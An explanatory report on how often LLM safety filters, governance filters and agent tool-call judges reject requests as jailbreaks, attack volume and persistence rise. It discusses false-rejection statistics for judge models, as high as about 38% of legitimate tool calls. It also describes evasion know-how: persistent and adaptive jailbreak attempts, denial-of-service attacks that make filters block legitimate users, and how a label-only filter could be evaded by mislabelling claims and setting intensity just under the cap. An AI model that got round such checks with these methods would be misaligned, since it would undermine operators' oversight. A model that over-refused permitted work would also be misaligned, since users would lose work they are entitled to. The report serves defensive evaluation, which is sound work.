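# How Often LLM Safety and Governance Filters Reject Requests as Adversarial Pressure Rises

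## What a rejection rate measures and how attacks can change it

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Safety and governance filters are programs that check what users send to an LLM, what it writes back, or what it is about to do on a computer, and reject whatever breaks a rule. A safety filter looks for harmful content, such as instructions for a weapon. A governance filter enforces the rules of an organisation or a state, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company. A filter that is on by default applies to every user unless someone with the authority turns it off.

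People try to get past these filters out of curiosity or to do harm, usually with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what its safeguards should stop. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. In red-teaming, providers pay or invite people to attack their systems to measure the safeguards.

A filter's rejection rate is the share of everything it checks that it rejects, rightly or wrongly. This is the easiest figure to get from the filter's log, but it isn't enough to work out how many attacks got through or how many legitimate users the filter turned away. Under attack, a filter can reject more and ordinary users can suffer, but either can happen without the other.

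### Where a filter sits

An input filter checks the user's request and can block it before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the model's answer and can withhold it from the user. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen et al., 2025) writes this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, and counts a jailbreak as successful only if it passes both filters and the final answer is harmful. One reason to use an input filter is that it adds little delay and lets the user see the answer as the model writes it (Peng, Michael et al., 2024, *Rapid Response*).

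AI agents are LLMs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file system or a web browser, so a filter can also check a tool call just before it runs. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) gives a separate judge model the original task and the agent's proposed tool call, and the judge returns "allow" or "block". If the task is to read a configuration file and the proposed call would send that file to an outside address, the judge should block it. A filter that checks only for harmful text could miss this call because its wording may contain nothing offensive.

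Stacking filters lets fewer attacks through but rejects more legitimate requests. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly reject 0.4% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent. Together they catch 99% of attacks and wrongly reject about 0.8% of legitimate requests. Real filters tend to miss some of the same attacks, so the gain is usually smaller.

A refusal, unlike a filter's rejection, comes from the main model, which its developers trained to decline some requests. The user may see much the same apology either way, but refusals and rejections have separate error rates, and one rate can change without the other. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) scored the refusals of one open model, Vicuna-13b, alongside a set of filters. The model refused 45.7% of the attacks, but only 15.9% of the prompts it refused were attacks. Xin and colleagues argue that earlier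 jailbreak studies, which often tested the model without filters, may have overestimated how well attacks work against a complete system. Papers do not always use the two terms consistently. For example, the "refusal rate" that Peng and colleagues report covers requests that an input filter stopped.

Instead of rejecting a flagged request, a provider can use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. The user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, so a count of rejections can miss the fallback.

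### From a score to a rejection

Many filters use a classifier, typically a smaller model trained on labelled examples, to score how likely an item is to break the rule. The filter rejects everything that scores above a threshold, which the operator can lower to make the filter stricter. Other filters have no such threshold. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such systems, notes that rule-based filters, which look for fixed patterns, take little compute and are easy to interpret but are weak against new jailbreaks. Ge's judge gives its verdict in words. To make either of these stricter, the operator has to rewrite the rules or the judge's instructions.

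When a filter uses a threshold, the choice of threshold determines two rates. The catch rate (true-positive rate) is the share of violating items that the filter rejects, and the false-rejection rate (false-positive rate) is the share of legitimate items that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. Axelsson (1999) describes the two extremes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper about alarms for computer break-ins. A detector that flags everything catches every intrusion but also flags every harmless event, while one that flags nothing raises no false alarms but is useless.

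Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AUROC* how much a detector's results depend on the data used to set its threshold. They studied jailbreak detectors that use signals from inside the main model while it processes a prompt. These detectors count as filters here because they give their own verdict. Setting the threshold involves scoring a few hundred harmless prompts and choosing a value that only a certain fraction of them, say 5%, exceed. That fraction is the false-rejection budget.

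One detector, with its threshold set on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, wrongly rejected about 5% of other prompts from that collection, as intended. It wrongly rejected between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on which of four models it was guarding, because those prompts scored higher. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-rejection rate back to around 5% but reduced the share of jailbreaks caught. With Llama-2 as the guarded model, the average catch rate over twelve families of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and to 12.5% when the target false-rejection rate was 1%. For one family, raising the false-rejection rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the catch rate from 11.4% to 100%. All of these attacks were published ones, and none was adapted to the detector.

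A false-rejection rate therefore depends on the threshold and the population of users as well as the filter. Published figures for harmless test prompts are often low. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports 1.83% for Llama Guard, 0.17% for GradSafe and 0.06% for JBShield, and attributes the two lowest rates to more permissive detection rules, which also let more attacks through. But when Tehabsim and colleagues tested GradSafe guarding Llama-2, with a threshold derived from curated prompts, it wrongly rejected 7.8% of real users' prompts.

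### The arithmetic

Let p be the hostile share, the fraction of requests that really do break the rule. Let T be the catch rate and F the false-rejection rate. Out of N requests, pN are hostile and the filter rejects pTN of them. The other (1 − p)N are legitimate and the filter rejects (1 − p)FN of those. Add the two and divide by N to get the rejection rate R:

R = pT + (1 − p)F

Precision is the share of rejected items that really were violations:

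precision = pT / R

For example, a filter with T = 95% and F = 0.4%, values within the range of the published figures above, might receive 100,000 requests.

| Hostile share p | Hostile requests rejected | Legitimate requests rejected | Rejection rate R | Precision | Risk per legitimate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 of 100 | 400 of 99,900 | 0.49% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 950 of 1,000 | 396 of 99,000 | 1.35% | 71% | 0.4% |
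| 10% | 9,500 of 10,000 | 360 of 90,000 | 9.9% | 96% | 0.4% |

Between the top row and the bottom row the rejection rate grows twentyfold. The filter has not changed, and neither has the position of a legitimate user, who faces a risk of 4 in 1,000 per request throughout. (The count of wrongly rejected requests falls from 400 to 360 only because the total is fixed and attackers now make up more of it.)

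The formula can also be written R = F + p(T − F), which shows why the rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the rate rises from 0.49% to 1.35%. Attackers may have grown from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, as in the table, or their share may have stayed at 0.1% while the false-rejection rate tripled, from 0.4% to about 1.25%. The overall rejection rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, almost all of the additional rejections are of legitimate requests. To tell the cases apart, the provider has to sample rejected requests and judge them by some means other than the filter.

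The same arithmetic makes it risky to apply a rejection rate from a test to production traffic, meaning requests from a deployed system's real users. R is close to T in red-teaming, where nearly all requests are hostile, but close to F in ordinary use, where nearly all are legitimate.

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls as attacks become rarer, and Axelsson's classic paper uses Bayes' theorem to show why. He imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. He worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Ge applies the same theorem to judges of agents' actions. The most precise single judge had a precision of 96.7%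 when half the calls were hostile, 60.5% when 5% were, and 22.7% when 1% were.

These numbers should alarm whoever has to review the rejected requests or wants to punish the people who sent them, because precision describes those requests. A legitimate user cares about F. In the top row of the table, four in five rejections are mistakes, yet 99.6% of legitimate requests go through. Precision is excellent in the bottom row, but legitimate requests are no more likely to go through than in the top row.

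F can also mislead because it is a rate per request, averaged over everyone. Someone who sends 50 legitimate requests a day, each with an independent 0.4% risk of false rejection, has an 18% chance of at least one false rejection that day. The risk is also rarely spread evenly. If 1% of legitimate requests come from people whose work looks suspicious, and the filter rejects 40% of those requests and no other legitimate ones, F is still 0.4%.

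### Three kinds of adversarial pressure

In this report, rising adversarial pressure means an increase in the share of traffic that is hostile, the strength of each attack, or the number of attempts an attacker makes. Each affects the calculation of the rejection rate differently.

The table shows that when the hostile share grows and T and F stay constant, R rises linearly and precision also rises.

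Stronger attacks lower T, which lowers the rejection rate. If the hostile share stays at 10% and the catch rate falls from 95% to 50%, R drops from 9.9% to 5.4%, while the number of attacks that get through rises from 500 to 5,000 per 100,000 requests. A provider that saw its rejection rate fall by almost half might well conclude that there were fewer attacks. Precision barely changes, staying at 93%, because it doesn't count missed attacks. A fall of this size in the catch rate is plausible. The judges caught 50% to 63% of 30 samples that Ge wrote by hand specifically to evade them, compared with 93% to 98% on the standard test. The sample is small and consists of new items rather than harder versions of the old ones, so it gives only a rough idea of the drop.

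With persistence, what counts is whether any attempt succeeds. If each attempt passes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt independently has a q = 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of n = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The attacker will therefore probably succeed, even though the filter rejects about 99% of the attempts. The chance of success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 300. Reducing q to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts raises it back to about 63%. If the successful prompt is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can reuse it for other questions.

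The 63% figure depends on attempts being independent. If they aren't, the true chance of success can be lower or higher. Suppose that one attacker in a hundred knows a trick that always works and the other ninety-nine know nothing useful. The average pass rate is still 1%, but a random attacker who makes a hundred attempts now has only a 1% chance of getting through, because the ignorant ones fail every time. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, at a single threshold, the same detector caught over 90% of some families of jailbreak and almost none of others, which suggests that this kind of clustering is common. By contrast, the formula understates the chances of an attacker who studies each rejection and adjusts the next prompt, because his pass rate rises as he goes. So 63% is best read as an illustration of how quickly small probabilities add up, not as a forecast for any particular filter.

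Persistence also raises the share of hostile requests, because one person who makes a hundred attempts adds a hundred hostile requests to the log. A higher rejection rate may therefore reflect many new attackers or one persistent attacker.

### How pressure can reach legitimate users

In the formula, p and F are separate terms, so increasing p does not change F. Other people's attacks harm legitimate users only if they change F. They could do so in at least four ways, but whether each occurs in a given system and how large its effect is are empirical questions.

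**A lowered threshold.** An operator sees a wave of attacks and makes the filter stricter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this raises T from 95% to 98% and F from 0.4% to 1.2%. While 10% of traffic is hostile, the change stops 300 more attacks per 100,000 requests and wrongly rejects 720 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false rejection. If the wave passes, the hostile share returns to 0.1%, and nobody resets the threshold, the stricter setting stops only three more attacks per 100,000 requests and wrongly rejects about 800 more legitimate ones. Replacing the filter with a more aggressive one can have the same effect. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* found that filters built on LLMs generally caught more attacks than simpler ones but also rejected more harmless prompts.

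**Retraining on new attacks.** Retraining a filter on recent jailbreaks may make it reject more harmless requests. In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested five ways of adapting a defence using a few examples of each attack. All five made the system reject more harmless queries from real ChatGPT users. The best method retrained the filter, then adjusted its threshold to keep the rejection rate for harmless queries at its previous level. That rate rose only minimally, and the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 15, even on variants left out of the retraining data. Some of this result may come from the retraining data, which included harmless queries from the same source as the test.

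Retraining can still lower T when F is held fixed. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced part of a detector's reference examples with ones that resembled a single family of attack, and reset the threshold each time to hold F at 5%. On Llama-3, the catch rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and the catch rate for the targeted family also fell.

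**Limits tied to an account or a conversation.** A provider can restrict an account after, say, three rejections, so an attacker would need more than thirty accounts to make a hundred attempts. But false rejections also count towards the limit, so legitimate users can be restricted too. At F = 0.4%, someone who sends 1,000 legitimate requests should expect four rejections and has about a 76% chance of reaching the limit. The risk is far smaller if the limit counts only rejections within one day. Some filters read the whole conversation because some attacks spread over several messages, but one odd message early on may then affect how the filter judges the harmless ones that follow. According to *HE-Guardrail*, even these filters remain substantially vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages. Public measurements of how account limits affect legitimate users are hard to find, so this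 route is the most speculative of the four.

Some attacks aim to make a filter reject other people's legitimate requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes this as a denial-of-service attack, meaning one that makes a service unusable. In its strongest setting, one filter rejected over 97% of users' legitimate requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports false rejections in 78% to 84% of cases with filters that check images together with text. Both results assume an attacker with full access to the filter's internals, which is realistic for filters that anyone can download but much less so for a provider's private one. Shi and colleagues add that frustrated users may switch the filter off, which would also help attackers who want the model to answer harmful requests. In the log, these false rejections look like caught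 violations, so the rejection rate rises just as it would during a wave of jailbreaks.

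## A simulated population with a rule-based governance filter

Providers rarely know how much of their traffic is hostile, but in a simulation the experimenter can change the hostile share and hold everything else fixed. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated a language model trying to persuade 80 agents to cooperate. A governance filter checked the model's proposals before they reached the agents. When rule-breaking proposals became much more common, the filter rejected almost four times as many, and the agents cooperated about as much as before.

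The two researchers and a colleague later argued for leaving such a filter on all the time. This result supports their argument only weakly, mainly because of how the simulation produces the proposals.

### How the simulation works

The agents are small numerical models, not LLMs, and they read nothing. Each has a disposition to cooperate (d), a susceptibility to influence (s) and an exposure (e), which rises when an influence campaign reaches the agent and then fades. At each of 100 time steps an agent cooperates with probability

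σ(−0.25 + 2.1d + 0.85es)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More exposure makes an agent likelier to cooperate. Exposure also spreads through a network in which a few agents, the hubs, have many links and most have few.

Every ten steps, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, receives a summary of the population and proposes an influence policy. The policy is a short record with labelled fields, including the message's theme, the type of claims it contains and its intensity from 0 to 1. The simulation adds variants of this proposal and some deliberately rule-breaking candidates, for a pool of six.

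The filter then rejects any candidate with the theme "fear", any whose claims are labelled "exaggerated" or "misleading", and any with an intensity above 0.80. An optimiser picks one of the remaining candidates, weighing the cooperation it should produce against the risk of manipulation. Finally, the governance layer cuts the chosen policy's dose by 30% and makes exposure fade faster.

De Curtò and de Zarzà call this whole arrangement the governed regime. They compare it with a "naive" regime, which applies the same hard rules and then takes the most intense survivor, and with an unconstrained regime, which has no rules and takes whatever should raise cooperation most. To rank the three they multiply four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

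score = C × A × I × F

C is the cooperation rate. A is autonomy, calculated as 1 minus 0.18 times the population's average of es. I is epistemic integrity, roughly whether the influence relies on honest claims, and F is fairness between hubs and less connected agents. Because the score is the product of these four factors, a high value for one can't fully make up for a low value for another. For example, cooperation of 0.90 and autonomy of 0.70 give 0.63 before the other two factors are included, while cooperation of 0.77 and autonomy of 0.98 give 0.75.

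### More violations, same outcome

The experimenters use a violation probability to control the share of rule-breaking candidates entering the pool. They ran the governed regime at 0.15, which they call benign, and at 0.70, which they call adversarial.

| Governed regime | Setting 0.15 | Setting 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rejections per pool of six | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Cooperation | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| Composite score | 0.741 | 0.741 |
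| Autonomy | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Intensity of the chosen policy | 0.450 | 0.570 |

The rejection rate rises from 10% to 38%, and almost nothing else changes. This is expected of any filter that catches every violation, as long as enough compliant candidates remain. The filter removes violating candidates before they reach the optimiser, so the optimiser has much the same options at both rejection rates.

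The last row is odd, though, because the chosen policy was more intense in the adversarial run. De Curtò and de Zarzà explain that the benign pool held fewer intense candidates that complied with the rules. But the prompt to Llama also states the threat mode, so the model's proposals may have differed between the two runs, which would mean the comparison changed two things at once.

### Why the filter rejected 38% and not 70%

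De Curtò and de Zarzà describe the adversarial setting as one in which 70% of the candidates break the rules. Over ten deployments, the filter rejected 23 of 60 candidates. If 70% of the 60, or 42, had broken the rules, the filter would have missed 19 of them, which would be a poor result for a filter that only compares labels with a list.

More likely, the pool never contained 42 violators. The paper describes the pool as a base policy, "feasible variants" and adversarial candidates, without saying how many there are of each. *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026), a follow-up with its own version of the filter, explains how the pool is built. Its pool starts with the model's proposal and two copies of it, one slightly more intense and one slightly less. Up to three rule-breaking candidates are then added, each with a probability equal to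 the violation setting, so violators can make up at most half of the pool.

If the first study used the same recipe, the expected number of violators at a setting of 0.70 is 3 × 0.70 = 2.1 per deployment, and at 0.15 it is 0.45. The observed 2.3 and 0.6 are well within chance for ten deployments. The filter also never rejected more than three candidates at once. If each of the six had had a 70% chance of breaking the rules, and the filter had caught them all, a total of 23 would be more than five standard deviations too low. (The first study counts six candidates every time, so extra compliant variants presumably fill the empty places.)

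The rejection log is also consistent with the three types of violator in the follow-up. The first combines fear with misleading claims, the second exaggerates, and the third is factual but too intense. All 23 rejected candidates broke the intensity cap. Ten also made misleading claims, six made exaggerated ones, and ten used the fear theme. Ten violators of the first type, six of the second and seven of the third would produce these counts.

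A filter with only the intensity cap would therefore have rejected the same 23 candidates. The run offers no evidence on whether the rules about themes and claims work by themselves.

The filter catches every violator and rejects no compliant candidate, so the rejection rate R equals the share of violators in the pool, which the experimenters set. In the follow-up, the rejection rate rose from 5.0% at a setting of 0.15 to 41.7% at 0.65, while cooperation, autonomy, integrity, fairness and the composite score stayed identical to three decimal places. The rules are the same in both settings and only the number of violators changes, although De Curtò and colleagues call the filter "threat-proportional" and write that its stringency scales with the threat.

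### What the comparison leaves open

Two settings are too few to show whether outcomes start to get worse at some level of pressure. With this recipe there is probably no such level, because even at a setting of 1.0 the filter would reject only three of the six candidates, and the optimiser would still have the model's own proposal and its two variants. Neither study includes an attacker who corrupts the model itself, which could change the result because the variants would inherit the problem and the filter might reject the whole pool.

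Each column of the table also comes from a single run. In the adversarial run, cooperation had a standard deviation of 0.049 across the 15 steps averaged. If those steps are independent and the benign run varied by a similar amount, this comparison could easily miss a real difference of three percentage points in cooperation.

De Curtò and de Zarzà repeated the experiment with five random seeds, but only in the adversarial setting. The governed regime's mean autonomy across those seeds was 0.989, slightly above the 0.988 of the single benign run, so the small loss of autonomy under attack, which they call the one measurable difference, may well be noise. They also state that all the original figures lie within the five-seed confidence intervals, but eight of the fifteen fall outside. For example, governed cooperation was originally 0.770, and the interval was 0.753 to 0.768. These gaps are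 small, and the three regimes ranked in the same order for every seed.

A more serious limit is that the filter checks only a policy's labels. It rejects a misleading policy because a field in the record contains the word "misleading", but someone trying to manipulate people would be unlikely to label a policy that way. In the follow-up, the model's instructions allow only "factual" in the claims field and leave fear out of the list of themes, so a script has to add policies that break the rules, already labeled. A separate call to the model writes the message after the filter has approved the policy, and the filter never checks that text. A rule that checks an AI agent's tool call has more useful information, because the call's fields determine what the computer will do.

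The near-perfect catch rate therefore shows that the code applies its rules correctly, but it hardly measures misclassification, which caused the mistakes of the filters in the previous section. The attacks also didn't adapt to the filter. An attacker who learned the rules could evade them by setting the intensity to 0.79 and calling the claims factual.

#### Who the legitimate users are

"Benign" in this study means fewer rule-breaking candidates, not legitimate users. The simulation has none in the usual sense, because its 80 agents are the targets of the influence and submit nothing to the filter. The closest equivalent of a legitimate request is a compliant proposal, for which de Curtò and de Zarzà report no false-rejection rate.

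A false rejection would also do less harm here than in a chatbot. If the filter rejects one proposal, the optimiser takes another from the same pool and the campaign goes ahead, whereas a chatbot user has no ready substitute for a rejected question.

The same research group did once test a checker repeatedly on a compliant policy. In *From LLM narratives to parameterized cooperation policies in multi-agent systems*, by de Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues (2026), an LLM critic rejected 20 of 20 risky policies and passed a moderate one in all five trials. Five trials of a single policy are far too few to estimate a false-rejection rate.

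The follow-up allows a better estimate. In it, de Curtò and colleagues varied the intensity cap on 2,000 artificial pools at a violation setting of 0.65. They report only the overall rejection rate, but their method for building the pools lets us work out what the filter rejected. An average pool holds three compliant candidates and 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 violators, for a total of 4.95. Rejecting only the violators gives 1.95 / 4.95 = 39.4%, the reported rate at the standard cap of 0.80. Rejecting one compliant candidate as well gives 2.95 / 4.95 = 59.6%, the reported rate at a cap of 0.70.

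| Intensity cap | Rejection rate | Compliant candidates rejected (inferred) | Types of violator rejected (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 79.8% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.70 | 59.6% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.80 | 39.4% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.90 | 26.3% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Tightening the cap from the standard 0.80 to 0.60 doubles the rejection rate. The filter already rejected every proposal that violated the standard cap, so all the additional rejections are of proposals that complied with it. De Curtò and colleagues note that a tighter cap would reject more proposals without improving the policy that the agents receive.

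The false-rejection rate at 0.80 is zero because none of the compliant candidates happen to exceed 0.80. Real proposals would not fit the rules so neatly. A city warning residents of an approaching flood might need a frightening, high-intensity message, which both the theme rule and the cap would reject even if it were true. Neither study includes such a candidate.

### The case for leaving the filter on

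In the follow-up, de Curtò and colleagues write that the filter can be "enabled by default without imposing friction on honest coordination". One solid point in favour of this is that the filter takes less than a microsecond per decision, which is negligible computation compared with running an LLM.

To show that the filter doesn't get in the way when attacks are rare, they would need to compare filter-on with filter-off in the benign setting. Both papers report only the governed regime there. For the first study, the published cooperation rates look like this:

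| Regime | Setting 0.15 | Setting 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Governed | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| Naive | not reported | 0.802 |
| Unconstrained | not reported | 0.873 |

The top row shows that a governed population does about equally well at either setting. It can't show how much governance lowers cooperation, because a filter that lowered it by the same amount in both settings would produce the same row.

The naive regime gives a rough estimate of the missing number. With no violators in the pool, an unconstrained system would probably choose the most intense compliant policy. The naive regime does the same under attack, once the hard rules have removed the violators, and it reached 0.802. If so, the full governance layer would lower cooperation by around three points even without attackers, and the hard rules alone would not lower it. The estimate assumes that the naive regime also skips the final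 weakening step. That seems likely, because its agents had 2.7 times the exposure of governed agents, although its chosen policies were only 12% more intense.

Governance reduced cooperation more under attack. Cooperation was 0.770 in the governed regime and 0.873 in the unconstrained one. All three regimes started from about 0.65, so governance removed nearly half of the increase that unconstrained influence achieved. For comparison, in de Curtò and colleagues' paper on turning narratives into policies, unstructured messages led to cooperation of 0.760 and structured policies to 0.826.

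De Curtò and de Zarzà accept less cooperation under governance because of how the unconstrained regime gets its extra cooperation. In all ten deployments, that regime used a fear-themed policy aimed at the hubs. Autonomy was 0.867, compared with 0.985 under governance, and the average gap in exposure between hubs and less connected agents was 0.493, compared with 0.082. They call the result a manipulative equilibrium, a stable state in which people cooperate for bad reasons, and argue that such cooperation shouldn't count as success. On their composite score, the governed regime gets 0.741 and the unconstrained regime 0.645.

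That position is reasonable, but much of the result follows from how the score is defined. The score calculates autonomy directly from exposure, and the governance layer is designed to reduce exposure after the filter has run. Some of the governed regime's advantage therefore does not come from rejecting proposals. Multiplying the other three published averages, without autonomy, gives 0.764 for the naive regime, 0.752 for the governed regime and 0.743 for the unconstrained regime.

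In the follow-up, the 30 agents are LLMs that judge each message. They cooperated slightly more with governance (0.300) than without (0.277), partly because manipulative messages put them off, but the difference was not statistically significant over five seeds. The simulation also marked governed messages as community-approved and manipulative ones as urgent warnings, which may have influenced the agents. With simple numerical agents in the same study, governance lowered cooperation from 0.922 to 0.728. Whether the filter reduces cooperation under attack thus depends heavily on how the simulated population responds to manipulation.

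Autonomy, which unconstrained influence reduced most in the first study, was higher without governance in the second (0.856 against 0.728), though the second study defined it differently. The governed regime still had the higher composite score because the score is a product that includes integrity, and a policy with misleading claims gets an integrity of zero. When de Curtò and colleagues removed integrity from the formula, the advantage disappeared. They reply that ignoring honesty would be a normative choice. Letting a zero for integrity cancel every other measure is also a normative choice, and using these results to justify a default requires accepting it.

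## Filters that check the actions of AI agents

An AI agent's tool call specifies a tool, the data the tool should use and often where the result should go. A governance filter can check the call with a rule or a judge model.

A rule compares structured facts with a policy. For example, when a robot asks to pick up a glass, its request comes with a record of the permission the action needs, how risky it is and which environments it suits. The rule looks up the robot's permissions and surroundings and allows the action only if everything matches. Requests with the same facts always get the same verdict, and a verdict can be wrong only if the facts are wrong or the policy doesn't cover the case.

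A judge model compares the proposed action with the task, so it has to infer the action's purpose. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives an extreme example in which an engineer fixing a fault and a thief issue the same command to read a stored password. A filter that receives only the command must treat both alike. A judge that also receives the task may tell them apart, but it will sometimes reject legitimate work by mistake.

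### No false rejections in 493 legitimate requests

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based filter on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. The filter first checks whether the robot may use a skill in its current environment, then whether the request stays within limits on things like force, speed and location. Each of 1,000 trials combined one of six skills with one of four environments, both chosen at random. About half the trials included an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone.

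The filter blocked 490 of the 507 unauthorised actions and allowed all 493 legitimate requests. The 17 unauthorised actions it missed broke rules that depend on context, such as a rule against using a skill in an environment that doesn't permit it.

That zero does not set the filter apart, because every other method in the comparison also rejected no legitimate requests, including one with no filter. Even a method that rechecked each request against force and speed limits 10–15% stricter rejected none. The simulation apparently produced few or no legitimate requests just inside the limits, where a stricter rule would wrongly reject them. Qin and colleagues attribute the zero to a clear separation between authorised and unauthorised requests, and they expect false rejections in real deployments.

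There is also ordinary sampling error. If the true false-rejection rate is f, the chance of seeing no false rejections in n independent legitimate requests is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Only legitimate requests can be falsely rejected, so n is 493 and the upper bound on the false rejection rate is 0.61% (0.75% with a two-sided interval). The true rate could therefore be higher than the 0.4% of the example filter in the opening section. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 legitimate requests with no false rejections. Even then, the bound would only apply to requests like those in the test, where the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate requests was clear, and not to settings where it is unclear.

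The zero also leaves out the effort and delay of getting human approval. In the environment that the robot shares with people, the filter blocks riskier actions unless a person approves them. When Qin and colleagues removed this requirement, the catch rate fell from 97% to 79%, so a good part of it depends on human approval. The simulation drew the approvals at random, so it didn't include any time spent waiting for a busy supervisor.

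A separate monitor can interrupt the robot mid-action. It detected 61% of violations in the main experiment and 96% at its highest sensitivity. Qin and colleagues note that higher sensitivity causes more false alarms, but they don't report how many.

### When facts are missing or close to a limit

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, ran a harder test of rules, using invented bank cases. An LLM had to approve, conditionally approve, escalate, defer or decline each case. In one version, the model received the bank's policy as text and interpreted it. In the other, fixed rules outside the model decided some cases. For example, one rule declined any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, and another deferred any case with a completeness score below 0.15. Further checks covered the quality of the model's reasons and how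 it chose between options.

They ran both versions on 300 cases under each of four conditions. Besides the baseline, one condition shifted risk scores (mostly upward), one removed information, and one moved many cases close to the rules' thresholds. None of these is an attack, but the last two disturb what the rules rely on.

| Condition | Empty deferrals, text policy | Empty deferrals, with rules | Accuracy, text policy | Accuracy, with rules |
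|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.3% | 7.4% | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Shifted risk scores | 50.0% | 13.5% | 42.1% | 86.8% |
| Missing information | 45.3% | 8.8% | 33.1% | 38.8% |
| Near thresholds | 46.5% | 25.6% | 33.9% | 63.6% |

A deferral is empty if it doesn't name concrete details of the case or doesn't explain why they prevent a decision, so the human reviewer learns little from it. The table gives the share of deferrals that were empty, not the share of cases deferred, so it doesn't show how many customers had to wait.

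When information was missing, accuracy with rules fell from 91% to 39%, close to the text policy's 33%, yet few deferrals were empty. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González treat this as their central finding and conclude that good governance and accurate decisions need to be measured separately. That conclusion is fair, but part of the result comes from the scoring. The rules produce their deferrals from templates, which automatically receive full marks. Of the deferrals the model itself wrote in the same version, about 41% were empty at baseline. The text policy's percentages are also very uncertain because the model rarely deferred under it. The difference in empty deferrals was statistically significant only when information was missing.

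The condition near the thresholds comes closest to what the robot simulation lacked. Fixed rules decided 53% of cases in that condition, up from 33% at baseline, with no attacker involved. All of these rules decline, escalate or defer, so this share is similar to a rejection rate. It is unclear how many of the additional interventions were mistakes, but overall accuracy fell from 91% to 64%.

One clear advantage of fixed rules is that their verdicts don't depend on how a case is worded. Reordering the fields and softening the language changed 33% of decisions under the text policy and 26% in the version with rules. The rules' own verdicts didn't change, so the 26% must come from cases the rules didn't decide and the model did.

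### How often judge models reject legitimate calls

Rules also depend on accurate information. Ge found that plug-ins in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, declare their own permissions and that nothing independently checks whether they keep to them. A rule that relies on a false declaration will let the plug-in through, just as the filter in de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulation would pass a falsely labelled policy. A judge might detect that the call doesn't fit the task, though.

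Ge gave five judge models the same instructions and tested them on 457 hostile and 464 legitimate tool calls, in Chinese and in machine-translated English. All five caught at least 93% of the hostile calls, but they wrongly rejected between 3.2% and 37.7% of the legitimate ones.

| Judge | False-rejection rate, Chinese | False-rejection rate, English | Precision at 1% hostile, Chinese | Precision at 1% hostile, English |
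|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.5% | 37.7% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.1% | 23.7% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5% | 29.2% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.7% | 20.1% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 12.3% | 23% | 7% |

The precision columns come from applying the opening section's formula to these rates. On the Chinese calls, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.0% of attacks. If 1% of 10,000 calls are hostile, it rejects 93 of the 100 hostile calls and about 317 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Hostile calls are then 93 of the 410 rejected, which is the 22.7% precision mentioned in the opening section. Ge attributes this figure to the best judge that runs on the operator's own hardware, but the rates match GPT-4o-mini, which runs in the cloud. The best local judge, Qwen2.5-14B, reaches a precision of about 9%.

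Details unrelated to the policy also change the judges' verdicts. Translating the calls into English almost quadrupled GPT-4o-mini's false-rejection rate but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's. Limiting the length of Qwen3.5-9B's answers cut its false-rejection rate on the Chinese calls from 34.1% to 29.3%. An operator who changed a setting like this would have to measure the judge again.

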